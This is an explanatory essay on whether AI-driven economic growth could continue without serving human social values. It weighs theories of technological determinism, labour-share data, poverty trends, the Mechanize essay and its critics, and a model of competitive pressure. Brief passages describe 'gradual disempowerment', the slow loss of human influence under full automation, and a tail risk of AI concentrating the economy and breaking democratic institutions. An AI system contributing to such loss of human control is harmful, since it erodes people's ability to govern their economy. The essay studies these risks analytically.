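# Whether economic progress driven by AI can run free of human social values

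## The claim and the terms it uses

People have argued since the first factories about whether technology and the economy advance because they serve human beings or would advance anyway. One pessimistic claim in this argument is that material progress can run free of human social values. An economy could keep inventing, building and selling more every year while people got less and less of what they care about. AI strengthens this claim because it might let machines take over the work, the management and perhaps even the buying that people now do.

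*Ascended Economy?*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the worry with an imaginary firm that sells batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology as a way to improve human life, its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice. Then a design algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a program that runs businesses better than any human replaces the chief executive. An investment fund with no human managers buys out the shareholders. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between automated factories, instead of into cars for people like the parent. Each step makes business sense and sales grow throughout, but nobody with a purpose outside business remains.

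### The terms

Material progress means growth in what an economy can produce and in the technology it can use. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* (2024), notes that reliable measures of it date only from the 1940s and that hardly any politician talked about pursuing growth before the 1950s. So growth had been going on for a century or more before governments made it a goal. On Susskind's account, growth comes from ideas about how to use finite resources more productively, so even "material" progress can happen without using up more resources.

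Social values are what people care about as members of a group, such as fairness, mutual aid, trust, care for dependants and a shared way of life. They differ from consumer wants. A shopper who likes cheap home delivery may also, as a neighbour, want the high street to survive. Social values also differ from health and income, since a well-fed, long-lived population could still see its communities break down.

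Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most specialists reject it. *Could AI drive transformative social progress?* describes this rejection as a basic doctrine of technology studies. According to that doctrine, technical and social factors interact, and where one kind predominates, it tends to be the social and political factors. Determinist views also vary widely in strength. In a 2025 essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago distinguishes the idea that technology is a central driver of progress from a much stronger view he calls "technocalvinism", which holds that the path of technology is preordained and nobody is to blame for following it.

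Full automation is a state in which machines can do every job at lower cost than people. A survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used nearly the same definition, adding that the machines must also do the work better. It concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone has yet built and installed them. The survey also told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. That exclusion sets aside some of the very jobs that social values might protect. (The combined forecast in 2023 gave even odds of full automation by 2116. A year earlier the date had been 2164. Neither is much use as a prediction now, but 48 years is a large shift for a single year.)

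The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Statisticians calculate it by dividing workers' pay by the value of output, according to the notes to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a US data series. The international figures in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) include wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their own work.

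Pay can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 and pays its workers 60. If output then rises by 10% and pay by 5%, the workers receive 63 out of 110, so they have more money but their share falls from 60% to about 57%. Something like this is happening in the United States. The labour share there fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) notes that the share was 63.9% in early 2000 and that the new figure is the lowest since records began in 1947. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the latest drop to a productivity boom in which output is growing faster than wages. AI cannot account for the whole decline, which began long before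 any effect AI may be having now. FRED shows the share falling by 1.8% over the year to that quarter, which is about one percentage point of the eleven lost since 2000.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Progress can run free of human values" could mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often shift between them.

The **steering claim** is that a society's values do not decide which technologies it develops and adopts. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the automation company Mechanize, defend it with little hedging in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. One objection is that societies have turned technologies down. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, and no country has taken up human cloning.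 Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power could be given up with little sacrifice because it had close substitutes, such as coal and gas. They accept cloning as a counterexample, but a weak one, because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge.

The remaining, narrower claim is that a society may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but will not forgo it. This is more believable than the stream metaphor but harder to test, because if a society did forgo a technology, a defender can always say the technology's advantages were not overwhelming enough.

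The **indifference claim** holds that markets respond only to purchasing power, not to human welfare as such. For example, a drug company might have to choose between curing a disease that afflicts a million penniless people and treating baldness in a rich country. The baldness treatment would bring in more revenue, regardless of which condition causes more suffering, and the company could choose it without anyone there being callous.

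The **independence claim** is that growth can continue even if people's needs and values are not met. It is a claim about what is possible, so someone can accept it and still expect people to do well.

The steering claim can be true even when a technology serves people well. Suppose a country of hand weavers hates the power loom, but its neighbours adopt it and export so much cheap cloth that the country has to follow or go broke. A generation later, its people are better clothed and better paid, and few would go back. Barnett and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI. They call full automation inevitable, but also desirable because they think it will bring medical cures and abundance.

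Another example is a mill town whose owner cares only about profit. If the workers are too hungry to stand or cannot read the instructions on the machines, output falls. The owner therefore has reason to pay them enough to eat, and may even fund a school. The indifference claim holds in this town, but the independence claim fails because growth there depends on workers being reasonably healthy and educated.

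Suppose a country votes to automate its whole economy and share the proceeds equally among its citizens. If the payments stopped, the machines would keep producing and the economy could keep growing, so the independence claim is true in this case. The steering claim is false, because the citizens chose the arrangement and can vote to change it.

The nightmare version of the battery firm requires all three claims to be true. If the public could still steer the process, it would stop or redirect it. If the market tracked welfare, it would not have shifted from parents to ore trucks, and if the economy still needed healthy and willing people, it would have stalled along the way. This also means that refuting one claim may not refute the others. Rising living standards, for example, do not show that the public can still steer.

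### The record since 1820

There is a serious case against the claim that economic progress driven by AI can run free of human social values. For two hundred years, growth has come with longer lives, wider literacy and less poverty. On this view, that is because people decide what gets invented and what gets bought. Inventors work on problems that bother someone, firms that make things nobody wants fail, and voters can tax or ban whatever they still object to.

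The numbers behind this view come from Moatsos's *Global extreme poverty*, which estimated what a basic diet, housing, clothing and heating cost in each country and year, and counted as extremely poor everyone who could not afford them. By that measure, 76% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10% in 2018. The number of extremely poor people hardly changed (757 million and 764 million), but the population grew more than sevenfold, so the number who were not extremely poor rose from roughly 240 million to nearly 7 billion.

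Literacy has risen in much the same way. In 1820, one person in ten over the age of 15 could read, and today 87% of adults can read and write, according to Our World in Data (2024). UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* gives 88% for 2024, with 739 million people still lacking basic literacy. Average life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025).

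The early figures are uncertain. Moatsos gives the data for 1820 and 1870 the lowest quality grade in every region of the world, and before 1884 his poverty lines cover only 23% of the global population. Early literacy counts often accepted a signature on a marriage document as proof, as Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* (2026) explains. Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan also criticize the recent figures, objecting in *New data on global poverty* that the World Bank's old line of $1.90 a day ignored what basic needs cost in a given place. These problems seem unlikely to overturn the fall in poverty from about three-quarters to a tenth, particularly as that fall appears in a series built to meet the objection about basic needs.

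Growth and welfare rose together over the two centuries as a whole, but the timing is more awkward for the optimists. The share of people in extreme poverty did not fall below half until 1956, so a person born in 1820 could have lived a long life while most of the world remained destitute. The share halved again by 2001 and once more by 2014.

The number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, but the bank now describes the reduction of extreme poverty as being at a standstill. UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) reports that the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015. The World Bank calls growth necessary for ending poverty but not enough without investment in infrastructure, skills and institutions. Similarly, Groupe d'études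 géopolitiques' *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024) argues that prosperity from technology is never automatic and depends on institutions, the type of technology and who controls it.

The record is also incomplete, because poverty, literacy and lifespan measure welfare but not trust, fairness or a shared way of life. Susskind, who wants more growth and thinks giving it up would be catastrophic, still blames it for widening inequality, threatening work, undermining politics and disrupting communities.

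Susskind also offers the best case against the steering claim. In 2008 the economist Nicholas Stern put the cost of cutting carbon emissions by 80% at 2% of GDP. By 2020 Britain's Climate Change Committee put the cost of eliminating them at 0.5%. Between those estimates, taxes, subsidies, rules and changing norms pushed inventors towards clean technology, and Susskind cites a 200-fold fall in the price of solar technology. People got much of the kind of progress they wanted. But solar power also turned out to be cheap, so we can't tell from this case whether a society can resist a profitable technology.

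### Why AI reopens the question

All of this happened in economies that depended on human labor. A power loom did the weaver's handwork, but people still had to repair and supervise it, keep the accounts and sell the cloth. Workers who lost one task could move to another that machines could not do, so employers still needed them.

Barnett and colleagues use the job of cleaning a room to explain the difference between helping workers and replacing them. A vacuum makes a cleaner faster, but each room still needs a person in it. If a robot can do the whole job, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. If the same holds for nearly every job, including newly created ones, displaced workers can no longer rely on moving into other work. The roles at risk extend beyond factory work to inventors, managers, investors and officials. Some researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment"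 for the slow loss of human influence that could follow.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho says AI differs from earlier automation because it takes over cognitive tasks, scales globally, has uses almost everywhere, and matters to national security. Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom. He also describes a path on which AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears the social fabric. He sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents this path as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

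So the two-century record cannot simply be carried forward. It shows that growth served people fairly well, and unevenly, while growth depended on them. How much of that would survive full automation turns on what was doing the work, and there are several candidates:

- Public choice over technology, meaning a society's ability to refuse or redirect an invention even when rivals adopt it, and to judge it by values that the invention has not itself reshaped.
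- Prices, which pass on what people want to the firms that could supply it, at least where those people have money.
- Human labour. Employers who need workers have to pay them and keep them fit to work.
- Human consumption, if it is true that somebody has to want the final product.
- Trust and shared norms, without which trade becomes slow and expensive, and which markets may themselves wear away.
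- Political control: the power of governments, and of the people who can vote them out or resist them, to tax, regulate and redistribute.

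## Theories in which technology sets the course of society

People doubted that a society can choose its technology long before AI. Karl Marx expressed this doubt most famously in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, his 1847 attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. He wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people gain new means of production, they change how they earn a living and therefore their relations with one another. A household can grind its own flour with a hand-mill, but a steam-mill costs more than a household can afford and needs a crew that arrives on time, so someone with money owns it and others work there for wages.

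This is shaky as a history of milling. Many feudal lords disliked hand-mills because they earned fees when peasants used their water-mills. In the fourteenth century an abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones. The sentence works better as a slogan for the general theory that Marx set out in 1859 in the short preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*.

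The preface separates productive forces (roughly tools, machines, skills and technical knowledge) from relations of production (who owns these things and who works for whom). Law, politics and ways of thinking rest on the relations of production. At first the property rules help the productive forces grow. When the forces outgrow them, the rules become "fetters", and a period of social revolution replaces the old rules.

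Suppose a town's guild allows each master weaver four looms. With hand looms the rule barely limits output, since a master can hardly supervise more. Once one engine can drive two hundred looms, the same rule forbids the most productive way of making cloth, and Marx would expect it to disappear. The weavers may think the rule fair and be proud of their guild, but in this theory material life shapes moral ideas, so these feelings don't decide whether the rule survives.

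### Why should the most productive arrangement win?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned these remarks into a precise theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). His development thesis is that "the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history". He argues that people live with scarcity, are clever enough to find ways of easing it, and are rational enough to use what they find. In his account, a society has the property relations it has because they suit the growth of its productive forces at that stage.

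A functional explanation explains a thing by its useful effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier. Capitalism speeds up invention and so seems to drive technology, but the theory requires technology to drive capitalism. Cohen addresses this difficulty with a functional explanation in which capitalism took hold because it speeds up invention.

Birds evolved light bones because those with heavier bones left fewer chicks. The political theorist Jon Elster objected that no comparable mechanism selects the fittest property system. In a weaving town, for example, the guild masters would lose from changing the property system, and they may also run the town council. The journeymen and merchants would gain from overthrowing them, but each would rather somebody else took the risk, so the town could stay poor for a very long time.

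Cohen replied that people can have good grounds for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. That is fair, but the naturalists could compare thousands of species, while historians have only a handful of great transitions to compare. The most promising mechanism is rivalry between states, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. A country that protects its guilds may lose a war to one that doesn't.

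In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, another philosopher, Joshua Cohen, raises a different problem. G. A. Cohen had decided that property rules count as fetters when production does worse under them than it would under some alternative, even if it is still growing. Joshua Cohen asks how to measure "worse", since it is unclear, for example, whether people who work longer hours for more pay have a higher standard of living. He also points out that many social arrangements may suit the same machines equally well. The theory then doesn't explain which of them a society gets, even when they differ in how fairly income is distributed, how widely political rights are held or how women are viewed. This matters for the steering claim because it means that even a fairly strict Marxist theory leaves people free to act on values that don't reduce output.

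The theory does at least rule some things out. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) reports that Cohen treated the collapse of the Soviet Union as dramatic support for historical materialism. Marx wrote in the 1859 preface that new relations of production cannot replace old ones until the material conditions for them have matured, and Russia in 1917 was poor and mostly agricultural. Cohen's explanation came after the event, which makes it weaker support than a prediction, but the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals, had said much the same in 1917.

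### Laws that arrive a generation late

The American sociologist William Ogburn agreed that machines usually change first, but he expected society to catch up. In *Social Change* (1922) he called the delay cultural lag. It occurs when one part of a culture changes and another part that used to fit it takes years to adjust, and people suffer in the meantime.

His best example is the industrial accident. In the age of hand tools, an injured worker could sue the employer for negligence. The employer could answer that the worker had been careless, had known the risks of the job, or had been hurt by a workmate's mistake. These defences made some sense while accidents were rare and usually someone's fault. Factory machinery made accidents common, and often nobody was to blame, because a belt had snapped or a tired man had slipped. Injured workers and widows went on losing in court for decades.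 American states began passing workers' compensation laws, which make the employer pay regardless of fault, only around 1910.

In this story fairness wins in the end, so Ogburn's theory implies that social values act slowly, not that they are powerless. The theory also leaves more room for politics than it first appears to. Germany introduced accident insurance in 1884 and Britain passed a compensation act in 1897, though their machines were not very different from those in the United States. The machines didn't determine the remedy either, since governments could have required guards on every belt and left the courts as they were. Ogburn later conceded that laws or ideas could change first and technology could lag behind.

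The timing should worry anyone applying this to AI. A delay of forty years does great harm, but it ends if the machines stay roughly the same during that time. If a technology changes every year and legislation takes ten years, the law never fits the technology in use.

### What "autonomous" means when people make every decision

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, went further than Ogburn. He argued in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) that technique had become autonomous. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including advertising campaigns and filing systems as well as assembly lines.

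Ellul used "autonomous" to mean that people still make the decision, but the result does not depend on their values. If a hospital has to choose between two operations for the same condition, one that kills 2% of patients and one that kills 6%, its surgeons will choose the safer one. Any other competent surgeons would choose the same operation, whatever their religion or politics. G. A. Cohen made a similar point about revolution in a footnote that the Jacobin article quotes, saying that insofar as the future is inevitable, it is inevitable because of what rational people are bound to do, and not in spite of it.

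Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". The operation that kills fewer patients may leave more of them unable to walk, or cost five times as much. Somebody has to weigh deaths against disability and money, and people will weigh them differently. Ellul's best answer is that large organisations have to justify their choices, so they prefer things they can count. A care home can record the minutes its staff spend with each resident more easily than whether the residents feel at home there. This tendency is real, but people can resist it by arguing about what to measure.

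In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people can lose control of technology without anyone seizing it. He pointed out that a technology works only if its surroundings supply what it needs. Cars need paved roads, fuel stations, driving tests, insurance and traffic police. Nobody votes for all of these together, but each addition makes sense given the ones before it. Once a town has spent fifty years building homes miles from the nearest shop, even residents who hate cars have to own one.

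Winner's other process, reverse adaptation, changes people's aims to suit the technology. Organisations that have built a large technical system look for things it could do, lobby the officials who regulate it and advertise to create demand for it. A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value the kind of knowledge that such tests can measure. If this happens often, popular approval of a technology is weak evidence that it serves people, since the technology may have produced the approval. Winner did not think any of this was inevitable. He compared it to sleepwalking, and wanted citizens to examine technologies before building their lives around them.

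### Do inventions come in a fixed order?

None of these writers had shown that technology itself follows a set path. The economist Robert Heilbroner tried to in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought a society could not reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

Heilbroner's evidence was that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that research moves along a frontier instead of jumping around. He added that technology makes no great leaps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He also believed that many scientists could say roughly what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years, which would be unlikely if inventions came about by chance.

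He attributed these patterns to two constraints. Technical knowledge accumulates slowly, and people also need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder, because a useful steam engine requires accurate metalworking, which requires machine tools and the capital to pay for them.

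The constraints on the order of invention are more convincing than the evidence that the order is fixed. A list of successful inventions looks like a smooth sequence in hindsight because it omits the failures. Heilbroner admitted that it is easy in this kind of reasoning to mistake "after" for "because of", and that he knew of no empirical studies of the question. The fixed order also limits those who develop a technology first more than those who adopt it later. Many African households, for example, got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

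Heilbroner also limited the theory in ways that people who quote his title tend to leave out. He argued that society affects which technologies take hold. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making guns and machines from interchangeable parts, but the system did not catch on for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild tradition. He also corrected Marx's claim that the steam-mill produces the industrial capitalist. The Soviet Union had factories much like those of capitalist countries, so he concluded that the steam-mill produces the industrial manager, who may work for a capitalist or for the state. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to predict who would be in charge of them.

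Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James. He thought it applied mainly to one period of history. Under capitalism, and under any socialism that aims to maximise output, technical change arrives as though from outside and people have to live with it. He wrote that this would last until there was far more public control over technology than existed in 1967. So in his account, technology develops independently of a society's values to the extent that the society has not built institutions to guide it.

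### Inventions made twice

Determinists from Heilbroner to the founders of Mechanize rely on simultaneous discovery to support their view. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is the normal case in science, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Many discoveries appear to have been made only once because a researcher who sees a rival publish first usually drops the project and leaves no trace of it. In *Convergence*, Kevin Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined a catalogue by Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas with several others to map 1,546 cases of simultaneous discovery. Kelly takes the result to show that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

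But frequent duplicate discoveries do not prove that every discovery was bound to happen. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reaching at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree. The chance that exactly k hands land on a given apple is about 1/(e × k!), where e is roughly 2.718. So about 368 apples get one hand, 184 get two and 61 get three. Merton had collected 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 were pairs and 51 were triples, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, close to the model's 3 to 1. In Price's model, about 368 other apples get no hand. People could therefore make many simultaneous discoveries and still miss more than a third of those within reach, at least until they try again.

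There is another reason why interchangeable inventors don't imply a fixed path for society. Barnett and colleagues use the example of Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Both men had learned the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies with a use for cheap metal. Their discovery shows that the method would have been found without either one of them, but it doesn't show what a society with other interests would have looked for.

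### The stirrup and the bicycle

Historians' standard warning about such theories concerns the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped to create feudalism. A rider without stirrups who hits something hard with a lance is likely to fall off. With stirrups and a good saddle, he can put the whole weight of a galloping horse behind the blow. Armies that fought this way needed warhorses, armour and years of training, all of which were expensive. According to White, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel recognised the value of this kind of fighting in the early eighth century, seized church land and granted it to men who would fight for him on horseback. White argued that this exchange of land for mounted service became the basis of a new social order.

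Critics disputed each step of White's argument. Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer complained in 1963 that he had built a long chain of deductions on very little evidence, including about when the stirrup arrived. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that few Frankish graves of the period contain stirrups and that Martel's campaigns depended more on sieges and foot soldiers than on cavalry charges. The Anglo-Saxons are also a problem for the argument, because White accepted that they had stirrups, yet they kept fighting on foot and did not develop Frankish-style feudalism. He answered that they had failed to understand what the stirrup was for, and suffered for it when they faced Norman cavalry in 1066.

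That answer gives up the simple version of the thesis, as White knew. He wrote that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to go through it. The answer also shifts the explanation from the stirrup to the Normans. If England had to adopt knights and fiefs, it was because people who already had them invaded.

Sociologists known as constructivists go further and deny that a technology has a single best form for society to discover. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case in 1984 with the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s partly because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders feared being badly hurt on it. Sporting cyclists did not want the air-filled tyre when makers first sold it as a cure for vibration, but then bicycles fitted with it started winning races. The low "safety" bicycle became the obvious design only after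 these groups had come to want similar things.

Still, most bicycles have looked roughly like that ever since, in countries with very different cultures. The dispute may be partly about scale. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy drew on a wide range of innovation research and concluded that early accidents have strong and lasting effects on the timing, order and details of technologies. But he suspects that the major technological paradigms would eventually appear if history ran again. Timing and details can be most of what matters to people living through the change.

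### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* revives the strong version of determinism and applies it to the automation of work. Barnett and colleagues argue in four steps:

- People discover technologies in an order that nobody designed, much as explorers find a coastline.
- Societies cannot refuse a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
- AI that replaces workers will eventually out-compete AI that helps them, so somebody will build it.
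- Full automation will do far more good than harm, so people should speed it up.

Mechanize sells automation, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, the fullest rebuttal, argues that these interests explain the essay's argument, because AI companies are desperate for talented people, who are easier to recruit if they think their choices won't change the outcome. Drago may be right about the motive, but that wouldn't make the argument false. He also has a commercial interest, having co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that individual users control.

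Barnett and colleagues base their claim that technologies are discovered on simultaneous invention and on the example of the Aztecs. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, street grids, a tax bureaucracy, professional soldiers and stone monuments. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They also list the wheel among the things distant civilisations invented independently.

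Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that the Aztecs could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that Roman methods for making very durable concrete were lost for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies never developed a state. The wheel is a good example against the essay because the Aztecs plainly had the idea, and it supports Heilbroner's distinction between inventing a device and putting it to use.

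Matthijs Maas collects more such cases in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America, functioned without writing. Pacific islanders used charts made of sticks to record how to navigate. Spaniards travelling down the Amazon in the 1540s reported wooden cities stretching for over a hundred miles, which later historians dismissed as fantasy. Archaeologists have since found traces of road networks and deliberate cultivation across an area of forest at least the size of France. Disease may have killed 95% of the people before other Europeans returned.

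The Amazon case shows a bias in the evidence for convergence. Stone lasts longer than wood, so societies that built in stone, as the Aztecs and the Spanish both did, are heavily over-represented in what we know about the past. Maas also points out that the reasoning is circular if people only count a society as a civilisation when it has monuments, writing and a bureaucracy, because all civilisations then share those features by definition.

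A determinist can reply that a premodern society such as Cahokia tells us little about modern San Francisco. Maas quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner says that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", which made the path of technology more regular in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. Maas answers that premodern societies also innovated, and that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies the industrial revolution needed. His cases show that more paths are workable than the essay allows. But the societies that took unusual paths were mostly far from their rivals, while today's AI companies sell to the same customers and read each other's papers. His evidence therefore weakens the case for a universal law more than the case for the prediction about AI.

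The essay lists failed attempts to control technology as evidence that refusing it does not work. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s lasted less than five years. These examples cannot establish a general rule without a similar search for attempts that succeeded.

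Drago prefers to ask whether people can change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) defines the term as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety. Drago's examples include the Moon landings and renewable energy, which Susskind also uses. His cleverest example is AI itself. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with pledges from donors who expected no return, and Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. These choices probably brought AI forward by years, but they do not show that anyone could have prevented it. Bringing a technology forward is much easier than holding it back, because a single enthusiast with money can speed up its arrival.

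Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a different objection, that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed when it has grown over time and could grow further. He accepts that humanity is not well coordinated now, but argues that a civilisation that did act on shared intentions could choose among possible technologies. This is close to Heilbroner's view that determinism applies to a period with weak institutions. If it is right, failed bans from the 1820s or the 1990s are weak evidence about what better institutions could achieve. Kulveit offers little reassurance about the timetable, however, because he expects a race between people building tools for coordination and people building machines that make human labour worthless.

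The essay relies on its contrast between a cleaner with a vacuum and a thousand cleaning robots to argue that AI that replaces workers must beat AI that assists them. Drago answers that tools for helping people have more potential customers than systems for replacing them, which leads to faster feedback and falling costs, as happened with solar panels. His argument rested partly on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved enormously since. He also concedes that the market for such tools depends on ordinary people having money to spend, so it could shrink as automation spreads.

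Even if Drago is wrong on this point, the essay supports a narrower claim than its title. It gives reasons to expect that somebody will build machines able to do every job, but physical constraints and the order of invention don't determine who owns the machines, which jobs people keep for one another, or how the proceeds are shared.

The claim that full automation is desirable has the least support, since only a short section of hopes backs it. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett and his colleagues expect people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead. Whether people could rely on these sources is a political question that can't be answered from the order in which inventions arrive.

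Saying that the future is fixed is also in tension with asking people to hurry it along. Speeding up automation is only worth the effort if its timing matters, and if timing matters, people still have an important choice to make. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, makes this point with the end of the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions of people driven from their homes.

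## How competition can override what a society values

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agreed with Lynn White that technology only opens the door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through". He said this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Dafoe set out the idea in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. Scholars mostly use that phrase to dismiss one another, and he wanted to separate the serious claims it covers. Some of them are hardly determinist. By "technological politics" he means that people use design to get their way, as when planners gave Paris long straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes harder to change as people invest money and skill in it. Other claims concern unintended consequences, which keep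 changing society in ways that nobody foresees or controls. Dafoe most wanted to know why some trends continue for centuries whoever is in charge, such as faster transport, stronger materials and greater energy use.

### How rivalry makes societies alike

In his explanation, military-economic adaptationism, many groups respond differently to the same invention, and some responses bring more wealth or military power than others. The groups that gain the most can then conquer their neighbours, take over their resources or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds of this competition, the surviving groups resemble one another in whatever helps them win, even if nobody wanted that result.

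Suppose a region has ten self-governing valleys. Nine let their young men stay home for the harvest, while the tenth funds a standing army with a harsh land tax and conquers two of its neighbours. The other seven must then raise armies and taxes of their own or be conquered too, so everyone soon pays a tax that nine of the ten valleys had rejected.

Dafoe treats competition's power to override values as one case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which the environment determines which ways of living spread. If bicycle makers compete only to please cyclists, then cyclists' tastes determine which designs spread, and the constructivists' account of the bicycle is correct. Tastes matter less when losing a competition means bankruptcy or military defeat.

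Economic pressure can override what a society values even without an invasion. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who thought that Britain's small local power stations suited its tradition of local government. Britain kept them until they became too expensive compared with a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had authorised the grid in 1926, so ordinary costs probably mattered more than the war.

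The theory is hard to test because much of the pressure works through fear. Dafoe thinks governments copy a stronger rival before any fighting starts, much as aircraft designers use wind tunnels to avoid crashing real aeroplanes. A historian who reads the cabinet papers will find ministers talking about national greatness, and may reasonably mistake ideology for the cause of the reform. The opposite mistake is also common. Steven Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing it.

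If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries took up twenty technologies since 1820. They found faster adoption when several states shared power than when a few dominated. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds adoption, but it is weaker than the sample size would normally imply, because the world has only one international system at a time and the observations come from a handful of separate periods. Faster adoption also doesn't show that countries gave up anything they valued.

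Dafoe's most important limit on where the theory applies is scale. Researchers who study one workshop or one decade tend to conclude that people's ideas and quarrels shaped a technology, while those who study continents over centuries tend to see technology follow a regular path. Dafoe thinks both can be right. In his comparison, someone watching a pond sees wind and thrown stones making waves, while someone measuring sea levels around the world finds that they follow the moon. Competition may therefore override a society's values even after they have shaped its technology for generations.

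Competition also has to be fierce enough to override what a society values. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but notes that politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that an adversary is getting ahead.

### How long a costly value can last

A simple calculation shows how quickly a society can fall behind if it gives up some growth to protect something it values. Suppose two societies start with equal output. One grows at a rate g each year, and the other gives up d of that growth, so it grows at g − d. After t years, the slower society's share of their combined output is 1/(1+e^(dt)). If it gives up 1 percentage point of growth, d is 0.01, and after 100 years its share has fallen from 50% to 1/(1+e), or 27%.

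| Growth given up each year | Share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 49% | 48% | 44% | 27% |
| 5 points | 44% | 38% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 20 points | 27% | 12% | 0.7% | almost nothing |

The underlying growth rate g cancels out of the formula, so faster growth alone doesn't put more pressure on a society to give up a value. It does if the value also reduces growth by more percentage points as growth speeds up. For example, a land-use rule that cuts a country's growth by a third reduces it by 1 point when rivals grow at 3% and by 20 points when they grow at 60%. No large economy has sustained growth close to 60% (China grew about 10% a year during its long boom), so the bottom row describes a hypothetical world in which automation has transformed growth.

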